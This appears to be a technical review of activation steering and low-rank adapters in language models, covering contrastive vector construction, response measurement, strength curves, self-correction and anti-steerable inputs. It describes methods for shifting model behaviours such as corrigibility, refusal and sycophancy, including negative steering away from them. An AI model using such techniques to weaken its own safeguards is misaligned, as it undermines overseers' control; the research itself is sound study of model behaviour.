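# Predicting how language models respond to steering, and what accurate prediction proves

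## Steering interventions and how their effect is measured

Steering changes a language model's output by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. One method adds a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the model's internal state, and the other attaches a small trained add-on (an adapter) to its weights. Researchers have used both to make chat models flatter users less, refuse more or fewer requests, and invent fewer facts. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering vectors with older ways of adapting a trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, while a steering vector changes the model's intermediate computations without changing either.

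A steering vector is easy to build and remove, but its effect is harder to predict, because the same vector can greatly change the answer to one question and barely affect the answer to another. Any prediction of that effect depends on the intervention and on how researchers measure the result.

### Layers, the residual stream and the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, which much of this research uses, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The model decodes the final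 vector in the stream into a prediction of the next token, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes.

That prediction starts as a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

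Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 13 reaches every later layer. Those later layers are nonlinear, so doubling the vector doesn't necessarily double its effect.

### Building a vector from paired examples

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from questions with two lettered answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept modification, one question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer (A) consents and answer (B) does not. The researchers run the model on the question followed by "A", run it again on the question followed by "B", and record the activation at the letter's position each time. They subtract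 one from the other and average over all the questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $x_i$ is a question, and $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the letters of the answers with and without the behaviour. The two texts in a pair differ by a single letter, so subtracting their activations largely cancels the content of the question. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes more of the noise. The earlier method could not do this because it subtracted just one prompt from another (say, "love" and "hate"). If (A) always marked the behaviour, the vector would partly be a direction for writing "A", so *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomises which letter marks it.

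Steering replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, whereas Tan and colleagues add it only at the last position. Both groups tried every layer and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat. The best depth varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, selected layers 11 to 16 in three models with 32 layers, but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

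The relative size of the change at a strength of 1 also varies, because both the vectors and the activations vary in length. Raj therefore reports relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. If the added vector has length 10 and activations there have length 50, the relative strength is 0.2.

Vectors can also come from free text. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, had each model write two responses to every prompt, one under an instruction to show the behaviour and one under an instruction to show its opposite. These responses have no answer letter at which to read the activation, so the researchers tried the average over all response tokens, the last response token, and the last token before the response. The last response token gave the weakest steering.

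### Other sources of a push

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe that multiplies an activation by a list of weights, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that a concept is present. The list has as many entries as an activation, so one can add it to the residual stream as a steering vector. However, the probe's training doesn't reward it for changing the model's output. A supervised steering vector, by contrast, is trained directly to raise the probability of example responses that contain the concept.

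A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has one vector for detecting the feature in an activation and another for writing it back. Steering with the feature means adding the second vector. In tests on 500 concepts per task in two Gemma models, Wu and colleagues found that these features did worse than plain difference-in-means vectors at both detection and steering. (Ordinary prompting beat all of the methods at steering.)

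Low-rank adapters (usually called LoRA) modify a model's weights. Much of a model consists of large matrices that multiply activations. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$ instead of $W$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$.

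### One formula for vectors and adapters

Ostermann and colleagues class adapters with fine-tuning, which is reasonable if one cares about how people make them. For predicting effects it is more useful to look at what each does to an activation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the basic step inside a layer, which multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. They write every intervention as a change to one or both:

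$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Subtracting the original step leaves the push, $\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$. An adapter changes only the weights, with $\Delta W = BA$, so its push is $m(BA)h$. A steering vector changes only the bias, so its push is $m\,\Delta b$, which does not include the input $h$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $A = (1, 0)$, $B$ the column $(0, 2)$ and $m = 1$. On the input $(3, 1)$ the adapter adds $(0, 6)$, and on the input $(-1, 1)$ it adds $(0, -2)$, which is in the opposite direction. The steering vector $(0, 2)$ adds $(0, 2)$ to both inputs.

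*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes the same point about real adapters, whose contribution to the residual stream depends on the input. In practice, though, the direction of that contribution may vary little. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that trained adapters added on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of vectors, the cosine similarity (a measure of alignment running from −1 to 1) had an absolute value close to one. Those adapters therefore added vectors along a single line, as the toy adapter does. Such an adapter is close to a steering vector whose strength, and possibly sign, depends on the input.

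The formula doesn't show that a bias change usually acts before a layer adds its output to the residual stream, while a steering vector is usually added afterwards. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that this difference affects how the two train.

A fixed push does not guarantee a fixed effect, either. The later layers combine it with a different activation on every input.

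### The response and its baseline

A steered model that refuses 60% of requests may have refused 60% before anyone touched it. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, make this the reason to compare every result with the unsteered model. The quantity to predict is therefore a difference, the response: the output with the intervention minus the output without it, on a stated measure. Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Control*, write it as

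$$\Delta R(a; s) = R(a; s) - R(a_0; s)$$

where $R$ is the expected measurement, $a$ the intervention, $a_0$ a declared baseline action such as "no change", and $s$ the state in which both take place. Everything except the intervention has to match: the prompt, the model with any adapter it already carries, the decoding settings and the scoring rule. Where the software samples, the random draws should match too.

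*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story generation, compared steered and unsteered runs on 100 matched random seeds. It shows why an unsteered baseline may not be enough, because part of any raw response can come from disturbing the model in any direction. A random direction lowered the outcome measure by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The intended directions still had large effects relative to the random one (+23.7 and −17.8 points at the lower strength). Raj drew 20 random directions for each of 109 interventions and found an average effect near zero. The two results are probably compatible, since the effects of random directions can cancel on average even when individual directions change the output.

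### Logit difference on a two-choice question

The simplest measure uses the same lettered questions used to build the vector. Tan and colleagues define the logit difference as the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Suppose (A) shows the behaviour and the unsteered logits are 2.0 for "A" and 3.0 for "B", a difference of −1.0. If steering changes them to 3.2 and 2.7, the difference becomes +0.5, so the response to steering is +1.5.

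Many researchers report probabilities instead, as Panickssery and colleagues and *Curveball Steering* (2026) do. In the case above, the probability of "A" rather than "B" rises from 0.27 to 0.62. If the logit difference had started at 4.0, the same response of +1.5 would have raised the probability only from 0.982 to 0.996. For a single question, the change always has the same sign on both scales, but a change that is large on one can be small on the other.

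Steerability summarises how a model responds across several steering strengths. Tan and colleagues average the logit difference over a dataset at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line to the averages. The slope of that line is the steerability. If the averages at strengths −1, 0 and 1 were −2.2, −1.0 and +0.5, the slope would be 1.35. The same fit can be made for a single input, and an input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that steering moves the model away from the intended behaviour on that input.

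This measure is precise and needs no judge, but if each letter always stands for the same answer, a gain cannot by itself show whether the vector controls the answer's meaning or its letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A, B and C always stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. Under all five reassignments, the scores followed the old letters more than the meanings, with shifts of 3.00 to 4.13 for the letters and −0.97 to 2.18 for the meanings. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the scores followed the meanings. Randomising the letters while building the vectors ought to make the scores follow the letters less.

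The logit difference also ignores every other token. Suppose the two answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 before steering and 0.004 and 0.002 after. The logit difference is 0.69 both times, so the response is zero, although the model has almost stopped answering the question. Xu and colleagues add a second quantity for this purpose. Their preference log-odds compare the two answers with each other, and their utility log-odds compare both answers together with everything else the model might write. In this example utility falls from 0.4 to −5.1. (In their experiments preference rises with strength and then levels off, while utility declines.)

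Finally, steering can affect multiple-choice answers and free text differently. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to its tone. It agreed when the prompt listed the two options and declined when the prompt left them out. Gao and colleagues found mismatches in both directions with published vectors. The refusal vector increased refusal a lot on multiple-choice questions but not in free text, while the sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern.

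### A judge's label on generated text

Researchers usually score free text by giving it to a second language model, the judge, with a rubric. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. Other studies use a yes-or-no label.

If a judge labels 6 of a model's answers to 20 prompts as refusals without steering, and 11 with steering, the response to steering is +5 in 20, or +0.25. The same result could come from 5 prompts changing to refusal and none changing away from it, or from 7 changing to refusal and 2 changing away. Only comparing each prompt's labels with and without steering can distinguish these cases.

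Judges can be accurate on clear-cut categories. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels for mistaken refusals with a human annotator's, and the two agreed on 248 of 250. Judges do worse when steering makes the text incoherent. Hundia and colleagues warn that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may score as hallucination. They keep a setting only if more than 28 of its 32 responses pass a separate fluency check.

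A judge also sees only the generated text. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term rewards and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model wrote that it preferred the "latter option", so a judge would record a failure. But at the token that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. None of the three short-term words was among the unsteered model's ten most probable tokens. The intervention had moved more than half of the probability to short-term words, which the judge's label would not show.

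### A vector of several scores

The third option is to score the output on several scales at once. The response is the list of differences between the steered and unsteered scores, and each entry is a response component. Wu and colleagues have a judge give 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. An unsteered answer might score (0, 2, 2). If moderate steering gives (1, 2, 2), the response is (+1, 0, 0). If heavy steering gives (2, 0, 0), the response is (+2, −2, −2).

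Wu and colleagues then combine the three scores into a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero. The moderately steered answer gets 1.5. The unsteered answer and the ruined, heavily steered one both get 0, so the combined score makes heavy steering look as if it had no effect. Reporting the three scores separately shows the difference, but it doesn't settle how much fluency is worth giving up for an extra point on the concept score.

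Steering can harm abilities that the chosen benchmarks don't measure. Raj set steering strengths to keep the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested the settings chosen under a three-point limit on other tasks. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by about 10 percentage points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 questions and most of the individual drops were within the noise, so the average is more reliable than any single drop.

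### Four things a predictor can get right

"Predicting the response" can mean four different tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the others. Here is an invented response on three scales, with a forecast of it:

| | Behaviour | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual response | +0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Forecast | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The forecast is right that the intervention has an effect and that the main response, the behaviour, increases, but the predicted change is only a quarter of the actual one. It gets two out of three component signs right if zero counts as its own category, and two out of two when counting only the components that changed. Seneque and colleagues report separate accuracy figures for whether there is an effect, for the signs of all components and for the signs of the nonzero ones. They do not claim to predict magnitude.

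A correct prediction of how much steering will raise or lower a measurement includes the direction of the change, but predicting the direction correctly may reveal very little about the size. Whether steering has "any effect" also depends on a cutoff, because two measurements of a sampled output will rarely agree exactly.

Each of the four can concern an average or a single input, and averages are much easier to predict. Across Raj's 109 interventions, the mean gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones, and for a typical intervention the two figures differed by 0.019. The gain on the first set of questions therefore accurately predicted the average gain on similar questions. In the refusal example above, a forecast of +0.25 would be exactly right on average but would not predict that two prompts would go from refusal to compliance.

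## How the output changes as steering gets stronger

A word can become more likely under weak steering and less likely under strong steering, and at high enough strengths the text becomes incoherent. For a single token, much of this follows from the arithmetic that turns logits into probabilities. Whole answers are harder to predict, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

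### What a small push does to the logits

Although the later layers are nonlinear, for a small enough push everything between the steered layer and the logits behaves like one large matrix, the Jacobian, with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes as one of those numbers changes. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular languages, derives the change in the logits as the Jacobian times the added vector. With steering strength $\lambda$ and steering vector $v$, that is

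$$\Delta \ell \approx \lambda\, J v$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the steering vector is $(0, 2)$. If the Jacobian's row for "yes" is $(0.5, 1)$ and its row for "no" is $(1, 0)$, multiplying each row by the vector gives logit slopes of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". At a strength of 0.1, the logit of "yes" rises by about 0.2 and the logit of "no" stays about the same. The Jacobian depends on the prompt and on the position in the text, so the same vector has different slopes on different inputs.

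The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the push, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes. Halving a small push therefore halves its effect but cuts the error to about a quarter.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested GPT-2-type models and found that first-order slopes predicted the effects of changing activations at many layers and token positions, but only within a limited range. They also describe checking whether two pushes are small enough by applying them together. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the pushes are too large for the first-order approximation. *First-Order Steering* (2026) relies on the same kind of approximation to turn adapters into steering vectors, which it then adds together to combine behaviours.

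*Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small disturbances from the input through a model's layers. In the middle layers, the size of a disturbance was proportional to its starting size raised to the power 0.993, where 1 would be exact proportionality. That size is the length of a vector inside the model, so it doesn't directly measure how the text changes. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) used a measure closer to the text. It made small changes to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and recorded how the most probable token changed on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of these token changes, and agreement fell as the weight changes grew.

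In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often had to be about as long as the activation it was added to, or longer. At that size, the Jacobian still gives the direction in which the output first changes, but there is no reason to trust its estimate of how much the output changes.

### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

Even if every logit changed exactly in proportion to strength, the probabilities would not, because they have to sum to one. If token $z$ starts with probability $p_z$ and has logit slope $s_z$, its probability at strength $\lambda$ is

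$$p_z(\lambda) = \frac{p_z\, e^{\lambda s_z}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{\lambda s_k}}$$

and the rate at which it changes is

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\lambda} = p_z(\lambda)\left(s_z - \bar{s}(\lambda)\right), \qquad \bar{s}(\lambda) = \sum_k p_k(\lambda)\, s_k$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average slope, with each token weighted by its current probability. A token gains probability only while its slope is above that average, so its probability can fall even while its logit rises.

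Suppose a model is steered towards joy and has three possible answers to "How are you?":

| | Logit slope | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 0.100 | 0.343 | 0.660 |
| "happy" | 1 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| "fine" | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 0.072 |
| Average slope | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |

At first the average slope is 0.5, so "happy", with a slope of 1, gains probability. But "ecstatic" gains faster, and its growing share raises the average. The average passes 1 at a strength of 0.90, where "happy" peaks at 0.380. At a strength of 1.79, "happy" is back to its starting probability of 0.300, and beyond that its response is negative. The prompt, vector and model are the same throughout.

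If the probability of "happy" had kept rising at its initial rate, it would have reached 0.60 at strength 2, more than twice its actual value. The straight-line prediction is wrong even though the logits in the example are exactly linear.

The logit difference between "happy" and "fine" depends only on those two tokens, so it would not show the fall in the probability of "happy". The logit difference rises by exactly 1 for each unit of strength. If those were the two answers to a lettered question, the response at strength 2 would be +2. Raj rescales the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one, and on that measure "happy" would rise from 0.33 to 0.79.

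Smooth changes in probability can also cause sudden changes in text. Under greedy decoding, this model answers "fine" up to a strength of 0.69, "happy" from there to 1.10, and "ecstatic" after that.

### A theorem about single peaks

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that this rise and fall is the normal case in a simplified setting. They assume that the vocabulary divides into equal-sized concepts with no words in common, and that each context contains words from only one concept. A next token has one fixed probability if it belongs to the same concept as the context, and a lower one if it does not. The model stores one vector per context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no attention or nonlinear layers. They also assume that the trained model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its data.

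Under these assumptions, a difference-of-means steering vector gives every token a constant logit slope. The slope is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after contexts that don't. The formula from the three-word example is then exact for the whole vocabulary.

The proof uses the average slope, which increases with strength because its rate of increase is the variance of the slopes, and that is positive unless all the slopes are equal. As strength goes from very negative to very positive, the average rises from the lowest slope in the vocabulary to the highest, passing each slope in between exactly once. A token with an in-between slope therefore has a single peak in probability, at the strength where the average equals its slope. Tokens with the highest slope become more likely throughout, and those with the lowest become less likely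 throughout. Words outside the target concept have lower slopes than words inside it, so they peak at lower strengths.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the total probability of the target concept always rises with steering strength, roughly along an S-shaped curve. In the example, the combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" rises from 0.400 to 0.721 to 0.928, because the probability that "happy" loses goes to "ecstatic". The direction of change is therefore safer to predict for a concept than for a single word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed that, near zero strength, the model's average prediction error on its training text grows with the square of the strength, which helps explain why weak steering can seem harmless.

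Real models break all of these assumptions, so the authors tested the predictions on eleven of them, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using twelve concepts. Each plot tracks the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. When the authors steered middle or late layers, most of these tokens rose to a peak and fell, while a few kept rising. The pattern held when they built the vector from only 10 pairs of prompts and when they steered only the last token. These results are good support for the shape of the curves, but the plots cover only tokens that end up probable at a very high strength, so they don't show how often the theorem holds for the rest of the vocabulary.

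The theorem predicted less accurately which tokens dominate at large steering strengths. In the simplified model, these are the tokens with the highest slope, calculated from the contexts. In the real models, this was generally true at the final layer but not at intermediate ones.

With steering at early layers, token probabilities still rose and fell, but the tokens that peaked or took over were less often related to the concept. If the concept were joy, a forecast that some words would peak would be right, but those words might not be joyful.

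For concepts in generated text, Gemma 3 12B judged 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but steering at early layers made them erratic, and "lying" gave messier curves than "joy". The judge was told to count any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a rising curve doesn't mean the text was usable. Judging errors can also look like reversals. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" produced a curve that rose early, dipped and rose again. The judge had been counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the early rise.

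At very large strengths, the change in output depends mainly on normalisation. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each block and before the logits, which removes most of the information about its length and keeps its direction. If an activation has length 50 and the steering vector is at right angles to it, adding a length of 10 turns the activation by 11 degrees, adding 50 turns it by 45, and adding 500 turns it by 84. The angle cannot reach 90 degrees, so adding more changes little. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, when the vector is added at every position, the logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This makes the output easy to predict but useless. With a steering vector for joy, the most probable tokens at a strength of 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

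### Preference and utility curves

The theorem concerns vectors in a simplified model. Xu and colleagues measured curves in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for steering vectors, low-rank adapters and local weight changes, which update one of a layer's matrices without the low-rank restriction. They used three tasks: a personality test for psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench. Each question had one answer that showed the concept and one that did not, and they computed the model's probability for each complete answer. The preference log-odds, defined earlier, compare the two answers with each other, and the utility log-odds compare the pair with everything else.

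All three kinds of intervention gave similar curves. Preference changed almost linearly at small strengths, positive or negative, then the curve bent and levelled off as steering got stronger. Utility was highest near zero strength, though slight steering sometimes raised it, and it fell on both sides before levelling off.

The straight section agrees with *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which found that the probability of a behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength rose, so its log-odds followed a straight line. The paper describes steering as adding the same amount to the log-odds for every input. Because the Jacobian changes with the prompt, this probably describes the average across questions better than it describes individual questions.

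Xu and colleagues fitted the preference curve with

$$\text{preference}(m) = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$$

where $m$ is the strength, $\alpha$ the initial slope, and $\beta$ and $b$ set the starting level. $D(m)$ is a decay factor, near 1 for weak steering and smaller for strong steering. The utility formula has a decay factor of the same form but no $\alpha m$ term, because the authors assume that steering doesn't push directly on utility.

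They report the quality of fit as $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a curve no better than a flat line at the average, and negative for anything worse. Most fits exceeded 0.95. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the decay factor has three adjustable numbers for positive strengths and three more for negative ones, which makes nine in the preference formula. Almost any smooth curve that rises and flattens would fit well. A more demanding test is to fit the curve on one set of questions and apply it unchanged to another. The results for preference on AxBench, across both models and all training methods, were:

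| Intervention | Fitted and checked on the same questions | Fitted on training questions, checked on test questions | Refitted on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.56 to 0.74 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Local weight change | 0.99 | −12.03 to −1.16 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

So the general shape carries over to new questions, but the exact curve may not. Vectors carried over best here, which makes sense because they add the same push to every input. Every vector scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on the power-seeking questions, but one scored −0.14 on the psychopathy test. AxBench is also a harsh test, with only 8 test questions per concept.

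### Are preference and utility independent?

Xu and colleagues assume that preference and utility are independent, so the probability of an answer is the probability that the model does the task properly multiplied by the probability that it leans towards that answer.

For two fixed answers, this multiplication always works. If their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the total is 0.6 and the first answer's share is two thirds. Multiplying the total by the share gives 0.4, the first answer's probability. The same holds for any other pair of probabilities, so no measurement at a single strength could refute the assumption.

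It can be wrong to interpret the total as competence at the task. Suppose steering lowers the two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.05 because the model is now more likely to give a third answer, which is equally fluent and shows the concept just as well. Utility falls from 0.41 to −1.73 although the output is no worse.

Preference and utility clearly change together as steering strength changes. In the three-word example, with "ecstatic" and "fine" as the two answers, preference rises by exactly 2 for each unit of strength. Utility falls from 0.85 to 0.50 and then rises to 1.01, because the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, leaving less and then more for the two answers. Nothing in this example has damaged the model, so a fall in utility is not enough on its own to show damage.

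### Leaving the region of normal activations

Xu and colleagues think strong steering causes damage by pushing activations too far from those the model produces on ordinary text. In their explanation, ordinary activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible activations, which researchers picture as a curved surface, or manifold. Training has prepared the later layers for points near that surface. A steering vector moves the activation in a straight line, so a long enough push takes it away from the surface, where the later layers work less well. Their decay factor $D(m)$ represents this damage, but a good fit to the curve doesn't show that the explanation is right.

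*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proved that a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no real prompt could produce, and extended the result to difference-of-means vectors. This also holds for weak steering, which often does no visible harm. So if steering harms the output by moving activations away from normal ones, the harm must depend on how far they move, not just on whether a prompt could produce them.

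*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The experiments used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and moved activations from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along a curved surface fitted to normal activations. The curved route took the outputs smoothly through neighbouring answers and kept them close to what the model produces without steering, while the straight route took them far from it. But these tasks are simple and have a natural order, and it is less clear what the surface looks like for a behaviour such as flattery.

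*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trained a second model on normal activations and used it to move steered activations back towards normal while keeping their meaning. In Llama 8B Base, for the same amount of the concept, this gave more fluent text than steering with sparse autoencoder features alone. If this correction had only cancelled part of the steering, the concept would have weakened too. This result is the best evidence of the three that abnormal activations cause some of the loss in fluency.

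Normalisation alone can make the output level off at large steering strengths, as the example with angles shows, so we can't tell from a plateau whether the activation has left the manifold.

### From the next token to a whole answer

The curves so far concern either the next token or the probability of an answer written in advance. When a model writes freely, small changes build up. If steering gave an off-topic token a 1% chance at each step, and the steps were independent, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. The steps aren't independent, though, because each token changes the context and therefore the Jacobian for later tokens, so one off-topic token can lead to more of them or to a correction.

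Whole answers can thus change in ways that a next-token measure would miss. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three ways of steering towards compassion. At high strengths, one lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while the other two did not lengthen them. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs and examined only the cases where this worked. The content often changed too, sometimes slightly and sometimes to a completely different topic. The average similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.56 when the model could write any sentence and 0.69 when its task was to repeat one.

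A steered model can change course partway through its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects. They steered the models towards something unrelated by adding a sparse autoencoder feature at every token. In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

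Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The large model differs from the others in more than size, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

Weak steering leaves the model little to correct, and strong steering makes the text too repetitive for a correction to succeed. In a test of ten strengths, restarts were most common at an intermediate strength, where they occurred in 2.7% of answers. Each strength had about 226 answers, so 2.7% is only six restarts, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

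Off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, even when there is no interference with its activations to detect. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the off-topic beginnings to the same model with steering turned off. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering, so continued steering makes the correction harder.

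After correcting itself, the model stays on topic even though the vector is still pushing it away, partly because on-topic text leads to more on-topic text. Across 447 corrected answers, the researchers scored the relevance of what the model wrote under steering in three situations. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 when continuing an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when continuing from its own corrections. On-topic context therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or something inside the model may counteract the vector. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero cut restarts by a quarter, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

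The prompt can also change how a model responds to steering. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was off-topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A forecast based only on the steering vector and its strength would not account for this increase.

Self-correction is still rare in steered answers, but the judge counted only explicit restarts, so the 3.8% leaves out any answer that drifted back to the question without one. The researchers also steered towards irrelevant subjects, which make a departure from the question easy to spot. It is unknown whether models correct themselves as often under other kinds of steering, such as steering that makes them less honest.

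## When steering pushes the output the wrong way

A vector meant to make a model more corrigible may do so on average but make it less corrigible on a third of the questions. It may raise the score of whichever option is labelled (A), so that relabelling the options turns a success into a failure. Or it may distinguish corrigible answers from others very well, yet make the model less corrigible on average when added. These failures have different causes, and all of them can happen at a fixed steering strength, unlike the rise and fall of a token's probability described above. Multiplying the vector by −1 fixes only the third failure, where the average effect is in the wrong direction.

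### Reversal on single inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how many inputs lead steering to push the output the wrong way. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, most from a collection of model-written questions about personality, opinions and risky tendencies. They fitted the steerability slope separately for each test question.

In every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. One would expect a share near half from a vector unrelated to the behaviour, because a slope of −0.01 counts as a reversal just as a slope of −2 does. But noise around zero can't explain all of the negative slopes, because in some hard-to-steer datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, and sometimes one of the clusters lay below zero.

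The Jacobian shows how one vector can have opposite effects on two questions. For a small push, the slope on input $x$ is

$$\frac{d\,\text{LD}(x)}{d\lambda} \approx g(x)\cdot v$$

where LD is the logit difference and $g(x)$ is the Jacobian's row for the wanted answer minus its row for the other answer. Suppose the vector is $(1, 1)$ and three questions have gradients $(2, 0.5)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1.5, 0.5)$. The slopes are 2.5, 2 and −1. The average is about 1.2, so steering "works", but it reverses one question in three.

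Gao and colleagues checked this approximation on the logit differences between answer letters. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.96 at a strength of 0.2 and 0.83 at 0.8, the strength they used in their main experiments. So for moderate steering, an input's own gradient predicts well which way its answer will move.

Tan and colleagues found that the slope varies from question to question partly because of the label on the wanted answer. Although they had randomised the labels, the models were easier to steer when the wanted answer was (B) in one dataset about corrigibility, and when it was (A) in one about self-awareness. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" worked better in most datasets.

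In these datasets, the effect of steering depends on which letter marks the wanted answer. Models also tend to favour one letter whatever the question, but that tendency is present with and without steering, so subtracting the baseline removes it. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 0.5 to the logit difference because of the behaviour and also pushes towards "A" by 0.8. The slope is then 1.3 when (A) is the wanted answer and −0.3 when (B) is. With balanced labels the average slope is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though steering pushes the output the wrong way on half of the questions.

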